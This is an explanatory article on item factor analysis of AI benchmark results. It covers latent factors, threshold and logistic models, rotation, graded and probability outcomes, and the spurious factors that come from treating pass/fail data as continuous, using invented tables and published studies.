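# Item factor analysis of AI benchmark results: latent capability factors, multi-category outcomes and biplots

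## Pass/fail results and the idea of a latent factor

Item factor analysis is a statistical method that infers a few unobserved abilities or tendencies from a table of outcomes on many questions. Psychologists and educational testers developed it for exams and questionnaires. Researchers now apply it to AI benchmarks, where the test-takers are AI systems (language models, or agents built on them) and each question or task is an item. *Estimation Methods for Item Factor Analysis* (Chen and Zhang, 2020) defines it as the factor models and inference procedures for categorical data, which are outcomes that fall into categories, such as pass or fail, rather than along a continuous scale.

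Item factor analysis grew out of factor analysis and item response theory. Charles Spearman began factor analysis in 1904, when he tried to explain why schoolchildren's grades in different subjects rise and fall together. Item response theory is a theory of testing that took shape in the 1960s and uses models to describe the chance of each answer to each item. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents these models as factor models for categorical data.

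Applying factor analysis to AI results raises two questions. The first is whether treating pass/fail, graded or unordered outcomes as continuous numbers produces the wrong factors. The second is whether the arrows in a biplot, which shows AI systems and items in one plot, mislead readers when an outcome has more than two categories.

### A table of passes and failures

Item factor analysis starts with a response matrix, which has a row for each AI system, a column for each item, and the outcome in each cell. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Data* notes that for agents, a row usually stands for a language model and its scaffold, the surrounding software that handles tools and retries. Any ability inferred from that row belongs to the model and scaffold together.

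In the invented response matrix below, 1 is a pass and 0 is a failure. Items 1 to 3 require calculations, and items 4 to 6 require recalling facts.

| AI system | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
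| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A and C have the same accuracy but disagree on every item. Accuracy also gives every item the same weight, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes, so passing item 3, which only two AI systems manage, counts the same as passing item 1, which four manage. The lost information matters when a decision depends on one kind of behavior. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) points out that two AI systems with the same score on HELM Safety, which averages five safety benchmarks, can differ sharply on a specific behavior, so the score cannot show that one of them is safer in that respect.

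The columns hold more information than the row averages, and factor analysis starts from patterns in the correlations between columns. Items 1 and 2 have identical outcomes, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with item 3. Items 4 and 5 are also identical, and each has a correlation of 0.33 with item 6. All nine correlations between the first three items and the last three are exactly zero.

### The linear factor model

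The ordinary factor model explains the pattern by supposing that each AI system has a position on a small number of unobserved dimensions, the factors, and that these positions drive its outcomes on the items. In compact form:

y = ν + Λθ + ε

For AI system i and item j, with two factors, the same equation reads:

yᵢⱼ = νⱼ + λⱼ₁θᵢ₁ + λⱼ₂θᵢ₂ + εᵢⱼ

The outcome is on the left. The intercept νⱼ is the average outcome on the item. Each θ is a factor score, the position of one AI system on one factor, and by convention every factor has mean 0 and variance 1. Each λ is a loading, which measures how strongly the item depends on that factor, and Λ is the table of all loadings. The residual ε is the rest of the outcome, which comes from quirks of the item and luck.

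The invented table is simple enough to solve exactly. Call the two factors calculation and recall. On recall, C, D and E score +1 and A, B and F score −1. Item 6 has an intercept of 0.5, a loading of 0.17 on recall and a loading of zero on calculation. The equation therefore predicts 0.67 for C, D and E, and 0.33 for the other three. Those are simply the pass rates of the two groups, since two of the first three passed item 6 and one of the last three did. That one was B, whose residual is 1 − 0.33 = 0.67. (No AI system can score 0.67 on a pass/fail item, of course. Item factor analysis works with the probability of a pass, and replaces the straight line with a curve that stays between 0 and 1.)

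Items 4 and 5 have loadings of 0.5 and no residuals, but only because their columns are identical. Wirth and Edwards (2007) remark in *Item Factor Analysis* that items are almost never perfectly related to what they measure. Six AI systems would also be far too few for a real analysis.

Shalizi (2016), in *Factor Models*, gives the test that Spearman used for a single factor. If one factor lies behind four items a, b, c and d, then r(a,b) × r(c,d) must equal r(a,d) × r(b,c), where r is the correlation between two items. For items 1, 2, 4 and 5, in that order, the first product is 1 × 1 and the second is 0 × 0, so one factor cannot account for the table. Spearman found that the equations roughly held for school grades and concluded that a general factor of intelligence must exist. Shalizi calls that step logically fallacious because the equations follow from the one-factor model but do not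 imply it. The equations later failed for larger batteries of tests, and the psychologist Louis Thurstone responded with a version of the model that has several factors.

This analysis assumes local independence, which means that once the factor scores are known, the outcome on one item doesn't help predict the outcome on another. Items correlate only because they share factors. In the linear model with uncorrelated factors, the covariance of two items is the sum, over the factors, of the products of their loadings. For items 4 and 6 that is 0.5 × 0.17, or about 0.08, which matches the table.

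A failure of the assumption can produce the same pattern of results as an ability would. Suppose that items 4 and 5 came from the same web page, and that only C, D and E had that page in their training data. The two columns would be identical, as they are here, and an analyst could easily mistake the shared source for a recall factor.

### Shared variance and all variance

Many analyses of AI benchmarks use principal component analysis, which is similar to factor analysis and often confused with it. It finds the directions in which the data vary most and describes each AI system by its position along the first few. Shalizi stresses that this is pure algebra, with no assumptions about probability. Unlike factor analysis, it also doesn't separate the variance that items share from the variance specific to one item. In factor analysis, the factors must account for the shared variance, and the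 rest goes into the residuals.

Once all items in the invented table are on a common scale, the first two principal components account for 76% of the variance and the two factors for 73%. The extra three points are variance specific to items 3 and 6, which the components include. The difference between the methods grows if the table gains a seventh item that correlates with none of the others, perhaps because its wording is garbled. The third principal component is then that item alone, while a factor analysis gives the item loadings of zero and assigns all its variance to the residual.

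Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes principal component analysis as a factor model in which every error term is zero. If a benchmark has an odd answer format that some AI systems handle badly, a factor model can assign that effect to the error term, while principal component analysis must count it as part of a capability. This may be harmless for someone who only wants to compress a table, but it makes principal component analysis a poor basis for claims about what AI systems can do in general.

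### Rotation, and where the names come from

The solution with a calculation factor and a recall factor reproduces the table's correlations exactly. So do infinitely many others. Take the two axes and turn them by 45 degrees. The first new factor is the sum of the calculation and recall scores divided by √2, and the second is calculation minus recall, divided by √2. The loadings change to match:

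| Item | Calculation | Recall | General level | Calculation over recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.12 | −0.12 |

System A had a calculation score of 0.71 and a recall score of −1. On the new axes, its scores are −0.21 and 1.21. Its predicted outcome on item 1 was 0.67 + 0.47 × 0.71 = 1, and is now 0.67 + 0.33 × (−0.21) + 0.33 × 1.21 = 1. Every other prediction also stays the same, because a change in the loadings can undo any invertible transformation H of the scores: Λθ = (ΛH⁻¹)(Hθ). Chen and Zhang show that there is even more freedom to choose the axes if the factors may correlate with each other, and that this freedom exists in item factor analysis as well as in the linear model.

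So one analyst can report that these AI systems differ in two separate skills, and another that they differ in general level and in a leaning towards calculation. Both descriptions fit the data equally well. Analysts usually choose a rotation that brings many loadings close to zero, so that each factor is associated with a small set of items. Varimax, a common choice, does this while keeping the factors uncorrelated. This is a sensible convention that makes the factors easier to interpret, but it does not improve the model's fit.

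Researchers name the factors after extracting them, and the names don't come from the mathematics. In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), researchers extracted four factors from results on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, and applied a varimax rotation. They gave GPT-5 the 100 items with the largest loadings on each factor, asked it for a description, and revised the result by hand. One of the resulting labels, "Formal, quantitative, multi-step modeling", may well be apt, but it is an interpretation of the 100 items chosen for that factor.

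The same researchers found a case where the obvious name for a factor would have been wrong. Task 15 of bAbI, a set of short puzzles, is supposed to test basic deduction. An item might state what each kind of animal fears and that Emily is a wolf, then ask what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the items by their loadings on three factors, the groups followed the answer word. One group consisted of exactly the 240 items whose answer was "sheep". Another held 326 of the 332 "wolf" items and three others. The AI systems apparently differed, at least in part, in which animal they tended to name, and labeling a factor "deduction" would have hidden that. Rotating the axes would not change the groups, because it preserves the distances between items.

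### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis

In the exploratory analysis described so far, every item may load on every factor, and the analyst rotates and names the factors afterwards. In a confirmatory analysis, the analyst decides beforehand which items belong to which factor and fixes the remaining loadings at zero. For the invented table, the analyst would fix at zero the loadings of items 1 to 3 on recall and of items 4 to 6 on calculation. This rules out the 45-degree solution, which has no zeros in those places. Chen and colleagues explain that well-placed zeros remove the freedom to rotate altogether.

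Stewart and colleagues fitted both exploratory and confirmatory models to results from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that AI systems should refuse. Their response matrix had 81 AI systems and 398 items. The exploratory models had one to ten factors with no restrictions. The main confirmatory model had three factors, one each for direct requests (199 items), requests embedded in a longer scenario (99) and requests for copyrighted text (100).

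Fixing the loadings in advance makes the factor names a hypothesis that the data can contradict. Kearns describes one AI study of each kind, both of which used scores on whole tasks, not single items. Burnell and colleagues (2023) extracted three factors from the results of 29 language models and then labeled them language modeling, reasoning and comprehension. Ilić and Gignac (2024) instead took their factors from a theory of human cognitive abilities and assigned benchmark tasks to them, but could not get an acceptable fit. This is evidence against applying the human theory to AI systems, though a good fit would not have proved that it applies.

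### Kinds of outcome

The most common entry in an AI response matrix is a pass or a fail. In SWE-bench Verified, a typical example, an AI system tries to fix a real problem reported in a software project, and the project's tests determine whether it succeeded. The Stanford AIMS Lab lists a matrix of results for 134 AI systems on 500 of these problems.

Other evaluations produce grades. In HELM Safety, two language-model judges grade each answer on a five-point rubric. The grades have an order, but the step from 1 to 2 may differ in size from the step from 4 to 5. Stewart and colleagues avoided this issue by converting the grades to pass/fail, counting an answer as a pass only if both judges gave it a perfect score. An answer that just missed a perfect score was therefore coded as 0, the same as a thoroughly harmful one.

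A third kind of entry is the proportion of repeated trials passed. CRUXEval, which asks AI systems to predict the inputs or outputs of short programs, reports a pass rate over ten samples per item. With ten trials, this rate can take only eleven values, so it is not continuous. If the trials were entered as ten separate items, local independence would be hard to defend because they all repeat the same question.

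Finally, some outcomes have no natural order, such as correct, wrong and refused. An AI system may refuse because it lacks the knowledge or because its developer trained it to be cautious, and a cautious system may know a great deal, so a refusal can't be ranked between a wrong answer and a correct one. Evaluators often avoid this problem by scoring every response as correct or incorrect before the analysis. For example, *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) scored "unclear", "maybe" and "impossible to answer" as incorrect. This rule is defensible for measuring accuracy, but the resulting 0s don't distinguish AI systems that hesitated from those that were confidently wrong.

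## The item factor model for pass/fail and graded results

### A hidden propensity and a threshold

To get a curve that stays between 0 and 1, item factor analysis keeps the linear equation but applies it to a quantity that nobody observes, the AI system's propensity to pass the item:

y* = λθ + ε

The AI system passes the item if y* is above a threshold τ and fails otherwise. As before, θ is the system's position on the factor and λ is the item's loading, but the residual ε now follows a normal distribution. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) model the items of six AI benchmarks this way.

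Since y* is unobserved, its units are arbitrary. A common convention gives both θ and y* a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The loading is then the correlation between the factor and the propensity, and the residual has a variance of 1 − λ². At a given θ, the chance of a pass is:

P(pass) = Φ((λθ − τ) / √(1 − λ²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

For an item with λ = 0.8 and τ = 0, the residual has a standard deviation of 0.6, so the probability of passing is Φ(0.8θ/0.6). This is 0.50 at θ = 0, 0.91 at θ = 1 and 0.996 at θ = 2. Raising θ from 0 to 1 therefore adds 41 percentage points, while raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 9. On a harder item with the same loading and a threshold of 1.6, the first increase adds 9 points and the second adds 41. How much a benchmark score changes when AI systems improve thus depends on the thresholds of its items.

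The threshold also determines the overall pass rate. If θ is normally distributed, so is y*, and a share 1 − Φ(τ) of AI systems will pass. Half pass when τ = 0, and about 5% pass when τ = 1.6. Item 3 of the invented table, which a third of the AI systems passed, would have a threshold of 0.43.

Other conventions for the units are equally valid. Kamata and Bauer (2008) compare four in *A Note on the Relation Between Factor Analytic and Item Response Theory*. Some fix the variance of ε at 1 instead of the variance of y*, and some set the scale of θ by fixing the loading of a reference item at 1. They applied all four to 1,000 people's answers to five pass/fail items from a law school admission test. The loading of the first item was 0.64, 0.83 or exactly 1, depending on the convention, yet all four versions described the same curves. A published loading is therefore hard to interpret unless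 the convention is reported with it. The choice of convention also affected a significance test. The variance of the factor was 0.68 with a standard error of 0.43 under one convention and 0.41 with a standard error of 0.15 under another, so only the second differed significantly from zero.

### The same model in the notation of item response theory

Item response theorists usually write the curve with a slope a and an intercept d:

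P(pass) = Φ(aθ + d)

This is the two-parameter normal ogive model. Takane and de Leeuw (1987), in *On the Relationship Between Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis*, proved that it is equivalent to the threshold model, with a = λ/√(1 − λ²) and d = −τ/√(1 − λ²). The slope a is the item's discrimination. For the item with a loading of 0.8, the discrimination is 0.8/0.6 = 1.33.

The proof concerns the probability of a whole row of passes and failures. A factor analyst starts from the joint normal distribution of all the propensities and finds how much of it lies in the region where each propensity is on the correct side of its threshold. An item response theorist takes AI systems at one value of θ, multiplies the probabilities of their outcomes on the separate items, and then averages over θ. Takane and de Leeuw show that both are computing the same integral, in a different order. Once θ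 is known, the residuals are independent, so the integral over the many-dimensional region becomes a product of one-dimensional integrals, each equal to Φ(aθ + d) or one minus that. The factor version also has a residual standard deviation for each item, but pass/fail data contain no information about it, so the analyst can set it to any convenient value.

Many analyses use a third form, Φ(a(θ − b)), in which the difficulty b = τ/λ is the ability at which an AI system has an even chance of passing. Items with the same difficulty can have different pass rates. An item with a loading and threshold of 0.8 has a difficulty of 1, as does an item with a loading and threshold of 0.4. But 21% of AI systems would pass the first and 34% the second, because the residual varies more in the second and lifts more of the weaker systems over the threshold.

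### Converting between loadings and slopes

Most analyses of AI benchmarks replace Φ with the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which has nearly the same shape and is easier to compute. The two curves match best after a change of scale. According to Camilli (1994), in *Origin of the Scaling Constant d = 1.7 in Item Response Theory*, σ(1.702x) has the smallest possible maximum distance from Φ(x), and that distance is just under 0.01. The logistic slope is therefore:

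a ≈ 1.702 λ / √(1 − λ²)

The normal and logistic curves match closely, but the relative difference between them is largest where failures are rare. For the item with λ = 0.8 and τ = 0, an AI system at θ = 2 fails 0.4% of the time under the normal curve and 1.1% under the logistic curve. This difference would barely change an average score, but it could matter to someone estimating how often a generally safe system misbehaves.

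To go from a slope back to a loading, the analyst must first divide by 1.702. Suppose that software reports a logistic slope of 1.49. Dividing gives 0.875, and the loading is 0.875/√(1 + 0.875²) = 0.66. An analyst who forgets the constant gets 1.49/√(1 + 1.49²) = 0.83. The factor then appears to account for 69% of the variance in the propensity, when the correct figure is 43%. In relative terms the mistake is largest for weak items:

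| Correct loading | Logistic slope | Loading if 1.702 is left out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 0.66 | 1.49 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 2.27 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 3.51 | 0.96 |

It is easy to leave out the constant, partly because published conversion formulas often assume the normal curve. Kamata and Bauer fitted a logistic curve to the admission test and reported a slope of 0.826 and a loading of 0.637 for the first item. They converted the slope without the constant; with it, the loading is about 0.44. The constant doesn't matter for their aim, which was to show that the four conventions agree with each other, and they warn that logistic and normal results need a scaling correction. Still, a reader who took 0.637 for a correlation would greatly overestimate it.

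It is also a mistake to divide the slopes by the constant when the model already includes it. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, write the curve as σ(1.702a(θ − b)), so their slopes need no division. Hardy and colleagues leave the constant out, so their slope for the same curve would be 1.702 times as large. The exact value of the constant matters much less. Debian's *rpf.ogive.Rd*, a software help file, mentions a proposal to use 1.749 instead, which would change the loading of 0.66 to 0.65.

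### Several factors

With two uncorrelated factors, the propensity is λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + ε, and the residual has a variance of 1 − λ₁² − λ₂². The chance of a pass becomes:

P(pass) = Φ((λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ − τ) / √(1 − λ₁² − λ₂²))

In R Documentation's *Convert response function slopes to factor loadings*, the conversion first divides all of an item's slopes by the constant, then divides each scaled slope by the square root of one plus the sum of the squared scaled slopes. An item's loading on one factor therefore also depends on its slopes on all the others.

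Because the formula adds the factors together, strength on one can make up for weakness on another. For an item with τ = 0 and loadings of 0.6 on calculation and 0.5 on recall, an AI system that is three standard deviations above average in calculation and two below average in recall has a 90% chance of passing under the formula. This is plausible if the system can derive the fact it can't recall. But if the item can't be solved without recalling that fact, the additive formula is wrong for the item, even if it fits well on average.

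### One general factor plus one for each benchmark

When the items come from several benchmarks, analysts often use a bifactor model. Every item loads on a general factor and on one further factor, which it shares only with items from the same benchmark. Hardy and colleagues use this form for item j from benchmark k:

P(pass) = σ(aⱼ₀θ₀ + aⱼₖθₖ − bⱼ)

Here θ₀ is the AI system's general ability, θₖ is its position on the factor for that benchmark, and bⱼ is an intercept with its sign reversed. They applied the model to more than 4,000 AI systems on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The leaderboard covered six benchmarks, so the model had seven factors, one general and one for each benchmark.

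The model includes benchmark factors because items from the same benchmark tend to correlate more strongly than general ability alone can explain. Suppose every item has a loading of 0.6 on the general factor and 0.4 on its benchmark factor, and all factors are uncorrelated. The propensities for two items from different benchmarks then correlate at 0.6² = 0.36, and those for two items from the same benchmark at 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The benchmark factor accounts for the extra 0.16. It represents whatever the items share beyond general ability, which might be a skill, an answer format or leaked test questions. An AI system with a high score on the factor for a mathematics benchmark does better on that benchmark than its general ability would predict, but it may still be weak at mathematics.

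Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, keep the general factor but let any item load on any of the additional factors, rather than tying those factors to particular benchmarks. They also train the model to predict each outcome twice, once with all the factors and once with the general factor alone, which keeps the additional factors from accounting for what the general factor should explain. Their data cover 65 AI systems and 109,564 items. For an AI system the model had not seen before, 16 well-chosen items were enough to predict its scores on 112 new tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. The model predicts well, but the additional factors have no fixed meaning, so researchers would have to interpret them after fitting the model, as with any exploratory solution.

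### A floor for guessing

An AI system that knows nothing will still pass about a quarter of multiple-choice items with four options. The curves so far fall to zero as ability falls. The three-parameter model, which van der Linden, in *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models*, credits to Birnbaum (1968), adds a floor γ:

P(pass) = γ + (1 − γ) σ(a(θ − b))

With γ = 0.25, an AI system whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. The floor also makes the item less informative about weak systems, since a pass may be luck.

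Analysts can set γ to one divided by the number of options or estimate it from the data. The estimate may differ from that fraction. Weak systems can score below it when a wrong option is tempting, and a system that always picks the first option will pass every item whose answer comes first. Although γ is called the "guessing parameter", it may also reflect something other than guessing. Stewart and colleagues found that a floor greatly improved the fit of a one-factor model to HarmBench, whose harmful requests offer no options to guess from. In such a case, the floor may improve the fit because the model lacks a factor.

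### Ordered grades

Graded outcomes need more thresholds but no new idea. On a five-point rubric, four thresholds cut the propensity into five ranges, and the range in which y* falls determines the grade. The chance of reaching grade k or higher is:

P(grade ≥ k) = Φ((λθ − τₖ) / √(1 − λ²))

The chance of receiving exactly grade k is this value minus the value for the next grade up. This is the graded response model, which Samejima introduced in 1969. Takane and de Leeuw extend their proof to it, so the choice between factor analysis and item response notation is again a matter of taste. With only two grades, it reduces to the pass/fail model.

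For an item with a loading of 0.8 and thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the chances are:

| Ability θ | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12.2% | 57.0% | 29.3% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| 0 | 0.6% | 19.6% | 59.5% | 19.6% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 29.3% | 57.0% | 12.2% |

The thresholds are evenly spaced in this example, but they don't have to be. If judges readily give a 4 but almost never a 5, the last threshold will be far from the one before it. The analyst therefore doesn't have to assume that the steps between grades are equal, as averaging the grades would require.

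Suppose an evaluator counts only a 5 as a pass, as Stewart and colleagues did with HarmBench. AI systems at −1 and 0 both fail almost every time, although their typical grades are 2 and 3. The resulting loss can be calculated from the Fisher information, which measures how precisely an outcome locates an AI system on the factor. For a pass/fail item with a logistic curve, it equals a²p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a pass, so it is greatest when p is one half. In the example, the pass/fail version keeps 91% of the information in the grades at θ = 2, where a 5 is about as likely as not, 47% at θ = 1 and only 6% at θ = 0. An evaluator would need about 16 such pass/fail items to learn as much about an average AI system as from one graded item. Counting a 4 as a pass as well would keep 61% of the information at θ = 0, so a strict cut is a particularly poor choice when few AI systems reach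 the top grade.

One reason to accept the loss is that every additional threshold is another number to estimate, and with 81 AI systems Stewart and colleagues preferred the simpler model. Another is that the graded response model assumes that all of an item's thresholds share one slope, which a rubric can violate. For example, moving from 1 to 2 might depend on whether the AI system refuses a dangerous request at all, and moving from 4 to 5 on whether it refuses politely. These are different tendencies, so thresholds on a single propensity cannot represent both.

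Grades that never occur cause a further problem. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) encountered it in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, where they applied the model to language models that grade other systems' outputs. They treat the quality of the output as θ and each wording of the judge's instructions as an item. A judge that uses all five grades has four thresholds, but one that only ever gives 3, 4 or 5 has two, because the data don't show where it would start giving a 1 or a 2. Choi and colleagues conclude that the slopes and thresholds of these two judges are not comparable, so they compare the estimates of θ instead. The same caution applies to benchmark items when no AI system in the sample scored badly enough to reveal the lower thresholds.

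### Repeated trials

If an AI system attempts the same item R times, the simplest approach is to treat the number of passes as a binomial count. This assumes that every trial has the same probability p of a pass, determined by θ through the usual curve, and that the trials are independent given θ. Eight passes in ten trials are then stronger evidence about p than one pass in a single trial.

Independence is as doubtful here as it would be if the trials were entered as separate items. The residual ε mixes the luck of a single trial with quirks that persist across trials, such as whether the AI system knows a particular fact. With p = 0.5, a binomial count of ten trials would be 0 or 10 only about once in 500 cases. If the residual consists entirely of persistent quirks, the count is always 0 or 10, and nine of the ten trials add nothing. Real data will usually lie between these cases, so a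 binomial model will tend to overstate how much the repetitions reveal about θ. Takayama and Shimizu point out that querying one AI system repeatedly can reduce the noise in its results but does not supply more AI systems for estimating the items' slopes and difficulties.

### Probabilities of the correct answer

For some multiple-choice items, an evaluator can record the probability that an AI system gives to each option. Once these are rescaled to add up to 1, the probability of the correct option is a response between 0 and 1 that gives more detail than a pass or fail. But many commercial systems don't disclose these probabilities, and a system that reasons at length before answering has no single probability to record. Takayama and Shimizu developed a method for putting systems with pass/fail responses and systems with probability responses on the same scale.

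They start from the two-parameter curve, μ = σ(1.702a(θ − b)), and choose the abilities and item parameters that maximize the sum over all responses q of:

q log μ + (1 − q) log(1 − μ)

When q is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary log-likelihood of a pass or a fail. When q is 0.7, it still reaches its maximum at μ = 0.7, although it isn't the logarithm of any probability. Its derivative with respect to the expression inside σ is q − μ, which averages to zero as long as the mean of q is μ. So the method requires the correct mean but not a full description of how q varies, as Papke and Wooldridge showed for fractional outcomes in 1996. Different kinds of response can be added up, so three passes in five trials and one probability of 0.7 count as 3.7 out of 6.

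The model assumes that pass/fail responses and probabilities have the same mean. Suppose an AI system gives the correct option a probability of 0.6. If it samples its answer from its probabilities, it passes 60% of the time and the assumption holds. But evaluators often make AI systems choose the most probable option instead. This system would then pass every time, so its pass/fail responses would have a mean of 1 rather than 0.6, and the assumption would fail.

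#### The simulations

Takayama and Shimizu first tested the method on simulated data in which the assumption was true. They drew slopes between 0.5 and 2, difficulties between −2 and 2, and abilities from a standard normal distribution. Each AI system gave five responses of a given type to each item. The basic experiment used 100 AI systems and 100 items to compare four designs: pass/fail only, probabilities only, pass/fail for half the AI systems and probabilities for the other half, and both types for every AI system. They repeated each simulation 100 times.

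Probabilities alone gave the most accurate estimates and pass/fail responses alone the least accurate. Having both types for every AI system gave less accurate estimates than having only the probabilities, even though it meant twice as many responses, because the method gives every response equal weight. For an item with μ = 0.5, the simulated probabilities had a variance of 0.012 and the pass/fail responses a variance of 0.25. The average of five probabilities then has a variance of 0.0024, and adding five pass/fail responses raises it to 0.013.

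The same thing happened when they added AI systems to an existing sample. Adding 50 systems with probabilities to 100 systems with pass/fail responses made the item parameter estimates slightly more precise than adding another 100 pass/fail systems. Adding pass/fail systems to a sample of 100 systems with probabilities at first made the estimates worse. In the experiments that used one fixed design, errors shrank as usual: item parameter errors were proportional to one over the square root of the number of AI systems, and ability errors to one over the square root of the number of items.

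The size of the advantage that probabilities have in practice is less certain. Under the shared mean, they can never be noisier than pass/fail responses, but Takayama and Shimizu had to choose how much less noisy to make them. They based the choice on studies of how much one AI system's probabilities fluctuate when the same query is repeated. The relevant variance also includes differences between AI systems of equal ability, since one may know a fact that another does not. They acknowledge that the studies did not measure this part of the variance, which could well be much larger.

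#### The application to MMLU

They then applied the method to MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and fitted a separate one-factor model for each subject. Probabilities came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and pass/fail results came from HELM, Stanford's collection of evaluations. Of the 6,544 AI systems, 6,465 appeared only in the Open LLM Leaderboard, 57 only in HELM and 22 in both.

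The assumption failed when checked on the 22 shared systems. Pass/fail results tended to give higher ability estimates than probabilities did for the same AI system. This may be because HELM had the systems give their most probable answer, so a system that gave the correct answer a probability of 0.6 would pass. When Takayama and Shimizu converted the leaderboard's probabilities into passes and failures by the same rule, average accuracy came much closer to HELM's. Differences remained in both directions for individual systems and subjects, and the two sources also used different prompts.

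For these 22 systems, the typical standard error of an ability was 0.126 with probabilities alone, 0.502 with pass/fail results alone and 0.175 with both, on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of 1. Combining the sources again did worse than using the better one alone. These figures treat the item parameters as known, and allowing for uncertainty in them raises the combined figure from 0.175 to 0.239. None of these standard errors includes the systematic shift between the two sources, so they understate the error in the combined abilities. The main benefit of the method is that it places systems with only pass/fail results, such as GPT-4 Turbo, on the same scale as thousands of others.

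Two AI systems with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if one of them does better on the items with steep slopes. In this analysis, AI systems derived from Mistral, a family of open models, tended to have higher estimated abilities in high school government and politics than other systems with the same average probability. The difference almost vanished once each item was weighted by its slope. Takayama and Shimizu point out that this follows from the method, which sets each ability so that the weighted average of the responses matches the weighted average of the curves, and so is not an independent finding about the families.

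About a quarter of the items (3,697) had an estimated slope of exactly zero, which means that success on them was unrelated to the factor. The method does not allow negative slopes, so this group would also include items on which stronger AI systems did worse, perhaps because the answer key is wrong. The average slope was 1.93 in high school government and politics but only 0.16 in high school mathematics. Part of this gap may come from the lack of a guessing floor. If most AI systems can do little better than guess when they must answer a mathematics question at once, the correct option will get a probability of around 0.25 over a wide range of abilities. A curve that must eventually fall to zero can fit this only by being almost flat.

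A last simulation shows that the type of response can change how many factors the data seem to contain. Takayama and Shimizu generated results for 100 items from a single ability and calculated how much of the variance the first principal component explained. It explained 49% for pass/fail responses, using estimated correlations between the underlying propensities, and 100% for exact probabilities, using rank correlations. Both figures are correct, but they describe different quantities. The slopes lay between 0.5 and 1.5, which corresponds to an average squared loading of 0.48, so the factor accounts for about half the variance of the propensities. The exact probabilities contain no residual, so the AI systems fall in the same order on every item. An analyst who didn't know this might conclude from the two figures that the pass/fail data needed more factors, even though one ability produced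 both sets of results.

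## What goes wrong when outcomes are treated as continuous

Most statistical software will run an ordinary factor analysis on a table of 0s and 1s without a warning. But the analysis can then split items that all depend on one ability into an easy group and a hard group, with a separate factor for each.

### Correlations between pass/fail items

The Pearson correlation of two pass/fail items, or phi, is smaller than the correlation between their underlying propensities. Two items with loadings of 0.8 on the same factor have propensities that correlate at 0.8² = 0.64. If half of all AI systems pass each item, phi is 0.44, because a pass is recorded the same way however far above the threshold the system was.

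Northwestern University's *The effect of items on latent structures* (2016) shows this with simulated scores for 200 people on nine continuous items that share one factor. The factor accounted for 30% of the variance in the original scores. Cutting the same scores into four categories reduced this to 26%, and cutting them into two reduced it to 17%. One factor was still enough to fit the data because every item had the same cut-off.

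Trouble starts when the cut-offs differ, because phi then has a ceiling. Suppose that 10 of 100 AI systems pass a hard item and 90 pass an easy one. The best possible agreement is for all ten to be among the 90. Even then, 80 systems pass the easy item and fail the hard one, and phi is only 0.11. If p is the lower pass rate and P the higher one, the largest possible value is:

φ(max) = √( p(1 − P) / (P(1 − p)) )

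For pass rates of 30% and 70% the ceiling is 0.43. Only items with equal pass rates can reach 1.

Phi therefore depends on which AI systems are in the table as well as on what the items measure. The two items with loadings of 0.8 have a phi of 0.44 when half the systems pass each one. If the systems improve until 90% pass each item, phi falls to 0.36, even if the spread of ability stays the same.

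### One ability, two factors

If six items each have a loading of 0.8 on a single factor, the propensities for any two of them correlate at 0.64. But if 10% of a large population of AI systems pass each of the first three items and 90% pass each of the last three, phi is about 0.36 for two items from the same group and 0.11 for a hard item and an easy one. The 0.11 is almost exactly the highest value phi can take with these pass rates, because 99.9% of the systems that pass a given hard item also pass a given easy one.

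Analysts often decide how many factors to keep by looking at the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one principal component, in units where a single item has a variance of 1. One rule keeps every factor whose eigenvalue is above 1. According to *Risky Business* (van der Eijk and Rose, 2015), methodologists almost unanimously reject this rule, but it is still the one used most often in applied social research.

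The two largest eigenvalues of the phi correlations are 2.04 and 1.38, so the rule gives two factors. For the correlations between the propensities, the largest eigenvalue is 4.2 and the other five are 0.36, so the rule correctly gives one factor.

After a varimax rotation, each hard item loads 0.59 on one false factor and 0.09 on the other, and the easy items have the reverse. An analyst could easily name the two factors "advanced reasoning" and "basic competence". A confirmatory analysis would not expose the mistake, because a linear model with one factor for the hard items and one for the easy items reproduces the phi correlations perfectly. That model estimates the correlation between the factors at 0.31, but the true value is 1 because they are the same ability.

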